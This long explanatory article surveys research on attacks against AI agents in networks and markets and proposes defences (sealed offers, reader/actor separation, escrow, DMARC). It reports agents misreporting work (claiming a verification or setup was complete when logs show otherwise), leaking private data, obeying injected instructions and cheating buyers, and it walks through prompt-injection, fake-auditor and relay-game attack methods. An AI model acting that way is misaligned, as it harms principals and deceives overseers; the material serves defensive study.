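In one attack, the researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the same victim about a nonexistent audit, in different words and at slightly different times, and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. The attacker controlled all three, so checking with the other two would not have given the victim independent confirmation.

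One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with privately, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where it could affect everything the agent did later. A third reported that it had completed the verification, but the system's logs had no record of it.

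Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", which is the point of the calculation above. The timing also suggested coordination, because three auditors working separately would seldom write within eight seconds of one another.

#### A false accusation

The second attack needed no fake identities to spread. The attacker persuaded one agent, called Bob in the account, to warn the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote and comment on the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from Bob. Some agents invented supporting details, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes.

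A reader who treated the 42 agents as independent witnesses would have thought the evidence overwhelming, though one attacker had made up the claim. Limiting the number of identities would have done little, because ordinary agents did most of the repeating. A limit on the attacker's posts would have had no effect, because the attacker never posted. Bob's good reputation made the claim more credible. A reader would have had to find out which agents had seen the behaviour and which had only read about it.

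Microsoft Research also found that a trusted agent can pass on a request without knowing where it began. The attacker told one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for another. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the second disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The questions contained no trace of the attacker, and a record of past dealings with the first agent would not have exposed the attack.

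#### Caution spreads too

A few agents became wary without being specifically told to. One posted frequent warnings about suspicious content, and another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers picked up the same habits before anyone attacked them.

This is encouraging, but the false accusation was also a security warning, and it spread in much the same way. A network that readily adopts warnings needs a way to tell true ones from false ones.

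The researchers ran case studies and reported no control groups. They say that "many" agents believed the auditors and that a subset resisted, but they give no counts or success rates. It is also unclear how much the manifesto contributed to later refusals, because the agents had seen more attacks by then. The test shows that these attacks can work on a live network, but a principal can't use it to estimate how likely they are.

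### Strangers who use up an agent's resources

A persuaded agent can waste far more resources than it uses to read one message. In another of Microsoft's attacks, a single message invited an agent to join a relay game by fetching its principal's private wallet data, sending it back, choosing another agent from the directory and forwarding the instructions. All six agents in the test group obeyed. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

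The victims' principals paid for the game's more than 100 model calls. If each call cost 0.9 cents, the price of reading a short message in the earlier example, they paid about 90 cents in total. A carefully researched message costs its sender about 4 cents, so the attacker could make them spend more than 20 times what it spent.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar waste. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers. Some agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and the others ran Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the attackers had no authority over the agents and simply wrote to them.

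One researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. The conversation went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That would cost 18 to 90 cents at the earlier example's prices, so the loop did little financial harm. More worryingly, the loop led one agent to schedule a task that would check for new messages indefinitely. In a separate test, an agent asked to monitor a file started two programs that would never stop, reported that the set-up was complete, and offered to build a bigger version.

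The agents didn't always fall into such traps. In an earlier attempt, one agent checked for changed files, waited about three minutes, found that nothing more had changed and stopped. Shapira and colleagues also record failed attacks, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing.

Some of the damage required hardly any persuasion. One agent's mail server stopped working after more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. The agents had also agreed to keep a record of every exchange with the sender. This record grew with each message, and the agents didn't tell their owner about the storage it used.

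Persistence within a conversation also worked. A researcher asked an agent for help with lost emails, rejected every solution it offered, and accused it of breaching his privacy. After the agent apologised, he said time was short and asked for a list in an exact format. The agent gave him details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, it sent him nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email but, when asked, forwarded the whole email with the number still in it.

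Standards for communication between agents can also give attackers openings. The A2A protocol lets one agent find another and give it a task, which pauses if more information is needed. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts many tasks, makes each one pause, and never supplies the missing information, so the tasks take up places that genuine customers need. Another attack makes subtasks refine one another in an endless loop. The researchers tested six kinds of attack on official sample applications for travel, healthcare and finance, and several worked every time.

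Ordinary limits handle much of this. The agent's software can cap attachment size, model calls per message and conversation length, and require the principal's approval for any program that keeps running. Paused tasks should expire. If an agent has room for 20 tasks, an attacker can block it indefinitely with 20 messages when tasks never expire, but needs 480 messages a day if they expire after an hour. Short deadlines will inconvenience honest customers who step away, so the software should save the conversation when a task expires.

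### Treating messages as data

The basic defence against prompt injection is to treat a stranger's message as information rather than as a command. Software can label the text as coming from outside, and developers can train models to give no authority to instructions inside it. Microsoft Research recommends treating messages from other agents the same way.

An agent can't ignore every request from a stranger, though, because some come from customers who need it to act. The rule therefore has to specify what a stranger may ask for. For example, a customer may cancel their own order but not see someone else's. The rule also has to apply to a request's effect, however the request is worded. Otherwise, an agent will refuse to reveal a number when asked for it directly and then forward the email that contains it.

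Many of Anthropic's products add probes, which inspect incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Some also have an "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that can block a dangerous action. The results for Fable 5.1 show what these protections add:

| Test | Without the protection | With the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
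| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen, Shade attacker | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, with auto mode | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the successful coding attacks. But the stronger attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario, still broke 36 of the 38 scenarios it had broken before. If an attacker can keep trying, lowering the success rate mostly delays a successful attack. The delay is useful only if the recipient notices the failed attempts and responds to them.

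Protections can improve quickly. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic's original safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while a newer set reduced it to 1.4%.

These figures cover only attacks, not the genuine messages that the protections block. If probes wrongly blocked 1% of a shop's 50 genuine messages a day, the shop would lose one every two days. Li and colleagues pair their attacks with ordinary tasks to measure both, and a principal choosing a product should ask for both numbers.

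Treating messages as data also does nothing about false claims that contain no instruction, like the one about a rival's software.

### Separating reading from acting

A more reliable arrangement is to give the reading to a component that can't do anything else. It works like this:

1. A reader model opens the stranger's message. It has no tools, no payment card and no access to private files.
2. The reader fills in a fixed form, for example with the type of request, the product, the quantity and the deadline.
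3. Ordinary software checks the form. It rejects a quantity that isn't a number or a request type that isn't on the list.
4. A second model, which has tools, sees only the completed form and decides what to do.

An injection can still corrupt the reader, but the attacker controls only a few fields. The attacker might change an order for ten boxes to 1,000, so large orders still need a check. The attacker can't request bank details if the form has no field for that request. The protection weakens if the form includes a free-text field, such as a summary, because the attacker's instructions could pass through it to the second model.

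In the earlier price example, reading a message costs 0.9 cents and the second model would add about 0.8 cents. The shop pays this extra amount only for messages that the reader passes on, so a flood of junk adds little. The loss of usefulness is probably a bigger drawback. A form can't hold an unusual complaint or the details of a complicated negotiation, so the principal has to handle those or accept more risk. The second model may also need private data to answer a simple question such as "where is my order?", but its software can limit each lookup to the sender's order.

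Separation also makes more messages from strangers worth reading. In the earlier triage example, if it cut the average harm of a junk message from 10 cents to 1 cent, the agent could open messages whose chance of being genuine was as low as one in 264, instead of one in 47.

Auto mode offers a weaker form of separation, in which the same model reads and acts but a classifier can veto its actions. No attack succeeded in 1,100 browser attempts on Fable 5.1 with this protection. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27%. Since successes cluster, it is safer to count the 110 scenarios, up to 2.7% of which might be vulnerable. The attacks also came from tests on an older model, Opus 4.7, so they don't show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who had practised on it.

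### Checking through a channel the sender did not supply

Microsoft's fake auditors fooled agents that tried to verify the claim, because the attacker had told those agents whom to ask. A useful check relies on information the agent had before the message arrived, such as the phone number on last year's invoice. If a message says a supplier has new bank details, the agent should contact the supplier at the address it already had and ignore any phone number in the message.

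Agents' own profiles are a poor starting point. Under the A2A protocol, each agent publishes a card describing its identity and abilities, but Li and colleagues point out that others can't easily verify what it contains. They test forged cards by giving an agent one genuine card and ten slightly altered copies, then asking it to identify the genuine one. For a supplier it already knows, a buyer's agent could avoid this problem by saving the card from an earlier successful order.

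Checks take time and sometimes a person's attention. If a call costs 50 cents of the principal's time and acting on a false claim would cost $1,000, the call is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud exceeds one in 2,000. But if all 154 junk messages a day contained a claim that needed such a call, the calls would cost $77 of the principal's time each day. The agent should therefore check only when it would otherwise take a costly or hard-to-reverse action.

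A new supplier may have no earlier invoice or mutual acquaintance for the agent to check. The agent can instead look for the supplier's address in a public business register, or start with a small order that it pays for on delivery. Both options are slower for the supplier than being trusted immediately, and most of the delay falls on honest newcomers.

### Limiting attempts by topic as well as by sender

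A limit per sender does not stop 154 messages from 154 addresses. The agent's software can also count how often strangers request the same risky action, such as changing a supplier's bank details. It should group these requests by the action the agent is about to take, because a sender can keep rewording a message but still needs the same change to the same account.

If the software considers at most three such requests, each with a 1% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance falls from 79% to 3%. But if the count resets every day, that chance rises to 63% in a little over a month. The software should therefore keep the topic closed until the principal has reviewed the three requests and reopened it.

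An attacker could use this rule to block a service. Three fake refund requests would close refunds to everybody, which would annoy a shop's customers far more cheaply than flooding its inbox. The software can reduce the damage by sending later refund requests to the principal instead of rejecting them. If five genuine customers a day ask for refunds and each request takes a minute, the principal spends $2.50 worth of time a day while the topic is closed. The attacker can also add fake requests to that queue, so the software should first show the principal requests from customers with a matching order.

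## Choosing among offers in markets and negotiations

A shopping agent asks for offers, so it can't treat the replies as junk or refer every one of them to its principal. An offer with no hidden instructions or false claims can still cost the principal money if the agent accepts it before a better one arrives.

### Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran the main early experiment on how agents choose. They simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The businesses were restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a directory, wrote to businesses, received priced offers and paid for one. The customer's gain from a purchase was

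*U* = *V*·*F* − *P*,

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $11 on average, a customer who pays that price for a complete order gains $11. If the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating, the customer loses $11.

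The agents did worse when they had more options. When the directory returned 100 search results instead of 3, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' gain still fell by about a fifth, according to *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's web summary of the work.

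Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra conversations filled the agents' contexts and brought in early offers from businesses that didn't fit the request. Early offers matter because the agents rarely waited for others. In a test with three offers, they accepted the first 60% to 100% of the time, a first-proposal bias that gave fast responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

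The published percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 purchases. That is too few to rank the models, but enough to show that they all strongly preferred the first offer. The order of the search results mattered much less. The better models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, wherever each appeared in the list. They evidently favored the first offer because they paid before the others arrived.

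Bansal and colleagues also had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or 50,000 satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection. In the stronger version, they announced an emergency and said the FBI was investigating competitors.

| Model | Accepted the first offer | Effect of false claims | Effect of prompt injection |
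|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Little | Some, from the stronger version |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% (contractors) | Little | Little |
| GPT-4o | 100% | Raised payments | Often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | Raised payments | Often took every payment |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | Raised payments | Often took every payment |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation but still took the first offer nearly every time, so a model that is hard to manipulate can still choose too quickly.

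A flood can exploit all of these weaknesses. An attacker who registers hundreds of businesses that almost match popular requests fills the search results with poor choices. If the attacker owns 90 of the 100 businesses that reply, and all reply equally fast, one of the attacker's offers will arrive first 90% of the time. The attacker can also try a different manipulation in each listing.

### Do newer models compare offers?

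Nobody seems to have repeated the first-proposal test on models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests that show a model several offers at once. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York and repeated each choice with the hotels in a different order. Five small or older models chose the first hotel 88–100% of the time, whatever it cost. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, mostly responded to price and quality.

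The models differed in how much they would pay for quality. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 a night for one more point on a ten-point review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay about $500. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 and Phi-4 Mini at $393. If a principal states only a budget, the agent's choice therefore depends in large part on which model it runs on.

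Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested shopping models in *A Cue's Hidden Price* and found that some preference for the first option remains even when offers appear side by side. This preference can be hard to detect because, if a test shows each product first half the time, an agent that always takes the first will pick each product half the time and look indifferent.

Principals may not notice when their agents choose badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a trial in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings. Agents running a stronger model got better deals, and the people who lost out didn't realise it. The traders were colleagues, so results would probably be worse among strangers.

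### Waiting, then comparing

If capable models can compare offers but may not wait for them, the agent's software can do the waiting:

1. The agent publishes a request with a deadline.
2. The software stores the offers as they arrive, and neither the model nor other sellers can read them.
3. After the deadline, the software removes offers that are incomplete, over budget or over the seller's limit.
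4. It shuffles the remaining offers and shows them to the model together.
5. If the choice is close, the software repeats it in a different order and checks that the answer stays the same.

A fast reply then has no advantage over a slower one that also meets the deadline. If more offers arrive than the agent can read, the software should pick some at random, because taking the earliest ones would make sellers compete on speed again.

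A small batch provides most of the benefit. Suppose honest prices are spread evenly between $80 and $120. The expected lowest price among *n* offers is

80 + 40/(*n* + 1).

The principal pays an average of $100 after reading one offer, $90 after three, $84 after nine and $82 after 19. At 0.9 cents per offer, reading nine costs about 8 cents and saves an average of $16 compared with reading one. Reading ten more costs another 9 cents and saves only $2 more.

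Keeping offers sealed prevents early ones from influencing the rest. In the simulated exchanges of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer pulled later ones towards it, even those from the other side of the market. Traders also tended to improve on the best current offer by the smallest amount possible. An attacker who can't win could still raise everyone else's prices by opening with a very high offer.

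Economists have long used a similar approach to match students with schools. Under a rule called deferred acceptance, each student applies to their first-choice school. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Admissions become final only when the rejections stop, so a school can replace an early applicant with a later one it ranks higher.

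In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared deferred acceptance with free negotiation, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents on one side had to pair up with five on the other. A result is stable if no two agents would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance gave stable results at least 86% of the time in every setting. Negotiation between randomly assigned partners did so at most 60% of the time. When agents chose whom to approach, most settings stayed below 70%, though a few reached 99% or 100%. Under deferred acceptance, the agents submitted honest rankings about 95% of the time in settings where people had done so about 55% of the time. However, none of the agents were hostile, and all of them knew one another's preferences, unlike strangers in a market.

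An agent can also learn to wait before choosing a buyer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller negotiating with three buyers whose opening bids were between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the model pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid. After training, it asked all three for the list price of $34.99 and watched how they responded. One buyer's bid jumped from $10.45 to $18.00, which showed that this buyer had more to spend.

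At the earlier estimate of 57 cents for a 20-round negotiation, an agent facing a flood of 100 fake buyers would pay $57 to bargain with all of them. It would do better to compare written offers first and negotiate only with the best three, which would cost about $1.71.

Waiting also causes problems for honest people. Someone with a burst pipe needs a plumber now, and a seller may have to keep stock aside until the deadline. A ten-minute deadline would suit most purchases from other agents, which can reply in seconds, but would exclude small businesses where a person answers the mail.

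### A limit on offers from each seller

Comparing offers together doesn't help if most of them come from one attacker. Suppose 20 honest suppliers and an attacker with 500 names reply to a request, and the agent reads 50 offers at random. It will find about two honest offers on average, and about one time in eight it will find none. If the market ties each seller to a verified principal and allows one offer per principal, the agent receives 21 offers and can read them all for 19 cents.

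The limit still helps if the attacker rents some credentials. With 100 credentials, the attacker gets 100 offers into the pool, and about eight of the 50 offers the agent reads are honest. By the earlier formula, the expected lowest price among eight honest offers is about $84, compared with $82 among all 20. The agent therefore loses little, provided it can tell which offers are honest.

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tested how well agents can do that. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest principal controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. These sellers sold cars in poor condition as good ones, and each wrote in a different style. If buyers' votes pushed the reputation of one of them below 0.3 out of 1, the principal replaced that seller with a new identity whose reputation started at 0.8.

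With three fakes among the market's 12 sellers, the dishonest principal took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers ran (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6). That is far below the fakes' three-quarters share of the sellers, so the buyers were suspicious. But bids fell from about ten per round to about six. Some of that drop reflects fewer cars from honest sellers, because each extra fake replaced an honest seller. Buyers also passed on more listings as the number of fakes grew, so the remaining honest sellers may have lost some sales.

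Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the fake sellers' scores fell to 0.4–0.5, but buyers made little systematic use of this difference. Karten and colleagues then told buyers to check whether each price and reputation fitted the description. With six fake sellers, this cut the fakes' share of revenue by about 30%. New identities started with a reputation of 0.8 instead of having to earn it, which probably helped the attacker a great deal.

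### Offers as forms

A seller who can write freely can also raise prices. Buecheler and colleagues measured this by adding a sentence to one of two matched products, then raising that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. With each of six kinds of wording, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, one sentence would let a seller charge about $21 more for $100 headphones. They tested the full set of sentences only on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

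Claims that resemble evidence are the most dangerous. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) compared an invented brand with a well-known one that had identical specifications. Claims of clinical trials or customer testimonials overcame the known brand's advantage 50–73% of the time. Scarcity claims, inflated reference prices and appeals to fear of missing out did so only about 10–13% of the time.

A short form, like the one suggested for inboxes, removes most of this text. It should include a field for a certificate only if the agent's software can check it with the issuer. Hiding sellers' names may also help honest newcomers. In Kireyev's test, 11 of the 23 models that weighed the options preferred all five large hotel chains to an independent hotel with the same price and measured quality. The software can show a seller's verified delivery record instead of its name.

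Sellers should have to state one total price on the form. In the simulated market of *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), sellers made their prices complicated, and an AI buyer with little room to reason found the best offer only 30% of the time. Giving the buyer a calculator raised this rate to 82%. Giving it 32 times as much room to reason raised the rate to 87%, but took about eight times as many tokens as using the calculator.

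For simple purchases, the final choice may not need a language model. In Magentic Marketplace, if the offers had come as complete forms, an ordinary program could have discarded every offer with *F* = 0 and taken the cheapest of the rest. The wording of an offer would not affect such a program's choice. The language model would still have to turn the customer's request into a list of requirements and judge things that don't fit in a form, such as whether a contractor's plan for a kitchen makes sense.

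### Binding offers and escrow

Comparing many offers makes an agent more likely to choose a false one. If one seller in ten lies about what it will deliver, an agent that takes a random offer has a 10% chance of picking a liar. If it compares 20 offers, there is an 88% chance that at least one is false, and the false offer will probably look the best. Sellers therefore have to lose something when their offers are false.

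A binding offer backed by escrow does this. Escrow means that a neutral party holds the money until the goods arrive:

1. The seller signs an offer with a price, a delivery date and an expiry time, and posts a deposit.
2. When the agent accepts, the market reserves the item, and the agent pays the escrow service.
3. The buyer inspects the goods on delivery.
4. If they match the offer, the seller receives the price and the deposit. If they don't, the buyer gets the money back and the seller loses the deposit.

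Let *P* be the price, *D* the deposit and *m* the chance that an inspection misses a fraud. A seller who delivers something worthless expects to gain *m*·*P* − (1 − *m*)·*D*, so fraud doesn't pay if

*D* > *P*·*m*/(1 − *m*).

For a $50 item and an inspection that misses one fraud in five, a deposit above $12.50 is enough to make fraud unprofitable on average. If the inspection misses half, the deposit has to exceed $50. The payment limits from trust graphs also reduce what a dishonest seller can take, but they don't recover the buyer's money.

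Sellers' agents break promises even when nobody tells them to cheat. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 agents in which accepting an offer didn't reserve the item. All five models tested tried to promise one item to several buyers. Over 15 simulated weeks, they made 71 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 107 when they had sales targets and deadlines. Reserving the item when the seller accepts an offer would prevent this.

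Wang and colleagues also told some agents to exploit other traders. GPT-5.4 followed this instruction most readily, and 55.5% of its sales ended with an unavailable or overrated item, compared with 13.9% under ordinary instructions. For GPT-5.5, the share rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Across the five models, average weekly earnings per agent increased from $20 to $33.

They then recalculated these earnings, assuming that any buyer who inspected an item would notice if it was missing or worse than described, and refuse it. Agents with ordinary instructions earned an average of $17.65, and those told to cheat earned $18.18. Inspection therefore removed nearly all the gain from cheating, though real inspections miss some problems. The market also had no inspection for shipped goods, which make up most of what a shopping agent would buy from strangers.

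Digital work is easier to inspect because other agents can repeat it. *SYLVA* (2026) proposes a market in which three other agents redo a job when the buyer rejects the result, and the seller loses its stake if its work was wrong. The stake is used to refund the buyer and never goes to the agent that planned the job, because that agent could otherwise profit by giving the seller bad instructions.

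These rules burden honest sellers. A carpenter with one table can't make binding offers to ten customers unless the offers lapse when somebody buys it. Deposits tie up money, as they do for senders of mail. Buyers can also cheat by falsely claiming that the goods they received were faulty, so somebody has to settle disputes. An attacker who poses as a customer could accept offers just to lock up a rival's stock, but requiring buyers to pay into escrow when they accept makes this expensive.

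### Eight markets under attack

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares several market rules under growing attack. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. The agents bartered, and an agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

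All the agents could talk to each other, and seven of the eight markets also had a formal rule. After 50 rounds without attackers, Ng and Shen added four hostile agents that always cheated. They raised the number to eight after round 100 and to 16 after round 150, when hostile agents made up 47% of the market. The next table shows the points earned per honest agent.

| Rule added to communication | Rounds 1–50, no attackers | Rounds 151–200, 16 attackers | All 200 rounds |
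|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| A regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Paid complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

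Under mediation, the two sides of a trade can hand it to a neutral program. If both do, the program carries out the exchange, and neither side can cheat. If only one does, the program follows a rule that the agents chose by vote at the start, such as cancelling the trade. This works like escrow with no fee and no disputes, because the simulated program can always detect whether the goods are there. Agents used mediation for 57.8% of trades.

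Contracts performed badly because they took too much effort to use. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let another 725 expire, and they broke 21.3% of those that came due. The contract market completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market without a formal rule. A market that requires escrow should therefore let traders set it up in a single step, or honest traders may stop trading.

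The final ranking was almost the same as before any attackers arrived. Contracts, complaints and punishment had already fallen behind by round 50, so most of their poor results came from the cost of using them. The market with no formal rule lost only 11% between the first and last 50 rounds, even though almost half of its agents were hostile by then.

Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with hostile agents that also ran DeepSeek-V3, and rewrote the attackers' instructions five times. In the strongest attack, these agents made 766 bait proposals, offering attractive trades and then cheating anyone who accepted directly. They also sent 1,099 divisive messages that each mentioned a real trade and added a suspicion nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. Honest agents earned 1,350 points, 13.3% less than the 1,556 they earned against simple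 cheats.

That drop may be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. Honest agents earned 14% more under the weakest attack. Ng and Shen suggest that those attackers helped by trading more, but two runs could also differ by that much by chance. Chance may also explain mediation's 15% lead over the market where agents could change partners, though it is less likely to explain its 29% lead over communication alone. Under the strongest attack, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived. This is better evidence of harm, although it also comes from one run.

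The attack was also small for a flood. The 766 bait proposals over 150 rounds averaged about five a round, or one per honest agent every three or four rounds. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of clever sabotage than about the effects of volume.

### One bidder with several names

Auctions also compare offers together, but an attacker with several names can defeat the best-known rule for selling several goods at once. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, bidders state what they would pay for each good or combination of goods, and the auction chooses the winners whose bids add up to the most. Each winner then pays for the loss it causes the others, as in the auction of queue places described earlier:

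payment = (the others' best total if this bidder had stayed away) − (the others' total in the actual result).

When each bidder has only one name, no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than their true value. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) shows that this is no longer true when a bidder can use several names.

Suppose an auction sells goods A and B. An honest bidder offers 12 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. The attacker values the pair at 10. If the attacker bids 10 under one name, the honest bidder wins and pays 10. But the attacker can instead bid 12 for A under one name and 12 for B under another. These bids total 24, which beats 12, so the attacker wins both goods.

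Without the first name's bid, the auction could accept either the bid of 12 for the pair or the bid of 12 for B, but not both, so the others' best total would be 12. In the actual result, the only other winner is the second name, whose bid is also 12. The first name therefore pays 12 − 12 = 0, and by the same calculation the second name also pays 0.

| | Attacker uses one name | Attacker uses two names |
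|---|---|---|
| Winner of A and B | Honest bidder | Attacker |
| Seller receives | 10 | 0 |
| What the goods are worth to the winner | 12 | 10 |
| Attacker's gain | 0 | 10 |

The auction rules measure each false name's effect with the other still present. The honest bidder would have tied with either name alone and lost only on the tie-break, so neither name counts as having displaced it.

The trick also works against an agent that uses a VCG auction to buy. Suppose an honest supplier asks 12 to provide both A and B, and the attacker can provide them for 10. The attacker uses two names, asking 0 for A under one and 0 for B under the other. Without the first name's offer, the agent would have to buy both goods from the honest supplier for 12, so the auction rule pays the first name 12. The second name gets 12 for the same reason. The agent pays 24 for goods it could have bought for 12.

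The attack is risky if other bidders want the goods separately. In the selling example, suppose one more person bids 5 for A and another bids 6 for B. The attacker's two names would then pay 5 and 6, or 11 for goods worth 10. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names never help in a VCG auction if an extra good always adds less to the other bidders' combined value the more goods they already have. The example breaks this condition because B adds nothing to the honest bidder's value without A but adds 12 with it. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) proves that VCG still gives the best allocation if all bidders follow a certain kind of cautious strategy that rules out overbidding. An attacker prepared to risk a loss wouldn't follow such a strategy.

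Other rules remove the gain from bidding under false names, but they can't guarantee that goods go to the people who value them most. The simplest is to sell everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid, so that nobody gains by splitting a bid across several names. But suppose one person values A at 8, another values B at 8, and a third values the pair at 12. The third person wins the bundle, which produces a value of 12, while giving A and B to the first two would have produced 16. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a rule that did better than bundling in simulations, though it too can misallocate goods.

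The value lost by making an auction false-name-proof can grow with the number of goods. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any false-name-proof auction of *m* goods achieves at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value in the worst case, which is two-thirds for two goods and a fifth for nine. Typical cases may be much better.

Bids also have to be binding. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies attackers who bid under many names, wait for the result, and then withdraw some of their bids. A rule that resists these withdrawals has to meet a stricter standard than one that resists false names alone.

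A buying agent can avoid the VCG problem by paying each winning seller exactly what it asked. The attacker who asked 0 twice would receive nothing. Sellers would have a reason to ask for more than their costs, so the attacker who can supply both goods for 10 would ask for just under 12. The agent would pay about half of what the attacker could have extracted with false names under VCG.

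## Stopping floods at platforms, providers and payment systems

A shop can protect its own agent from a flood without making the flood much less profitable. Suppose a sender writes a million personalized messages at 0.38 cents each, the price given earlier for a cheap model, and one recipient in 2,500 pays $20. The sender spends $3,800 and takes in $8,000. If one recipient installs a perfect filter, the sender's expected income falls by only 0.8 cents.

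Suppose a mail provider that serves 60% of the recipients blocks the whole campaign. Income falls to $3,200, so the sender loses $600. But a sender who knows which addresses belong to that provider can skip them, spend $1,520 on the others and still make $1,680. If a payment company refuses 60% of the payments instead, income also falls to $3,200, but the sender has no unprotected group to target instead. This benefits everyone on the list, including people with no filter.

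Security researchers were slow to think about spam this way. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who helped trace the spam business, said in USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage* that his field had poorly understood how attackers made money, so it missed that its technical measures "played minor roles, at best".

### Checking which domain sent an email

The sender's software fills in the "From" line of an email, so a fraudster can put a bank's address there. Mail operators developed three standards to deal with this.

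| Standard | What the recipient's mail server checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Whether the domain's owner has listed the server that sent the message | The domain it checks can differ from the one in the "From" line |
| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Whether the message has a valid digital signature from a domain | The signing domain can also differ from the one in the "From" line |
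| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) | Whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the "From" line | Similar-looking domains and misleading display names |

Suppose a fraudster sends the shop an invoice with a supplier.example address in the "From" line. The fraudster can pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain, but the message then fails DMARC because that domain doesn't match the one in the "From" line. The real supplier can publish a request for recipients to reject such messages. If the fraudster instead registers suppliers.example and sends the invoice from there, it passes all three checks.

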